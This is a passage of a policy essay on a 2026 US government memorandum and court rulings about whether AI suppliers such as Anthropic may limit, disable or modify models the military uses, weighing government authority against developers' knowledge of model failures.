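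The June memorandum made the government's position a general rule. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. Freedberg (2026) makes the same connection in its headline, *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*.

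Courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's action. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

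The government has a good argument about authority, because voters can remove a president but not a company's executives. A commander also needs to know during an operation that her software will still work in an hour. The requirement to approve modifications supports human control too, since an unannounced update could change how a targeting tool behaves after its users have learned its weaknesses.

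The company's argument is that a developer may know better than any officer which tasks its model can't do reliably, and the tracing condition requires someone involved to have that understanding. "Any lawful use" also provides little protection where the law is unsettled, and governments in Geneva couldn't agree to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons.

The two sides' strongest arguments concern different powers. If a supplier refuses in advance to sell a model for some purpose, the military is free to buy another, and no operation is interrupted. But no army would sensibly let a supplier switch off a model during a battle. A contract could allow the advance refusal and forbid the shutdown, while requiring the developer to disclose the model's known failures. Such a contract would bind only one supplier, however. If its competitors accept "any lawful use", the limits on military AI will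 still depend on the government's own rules.
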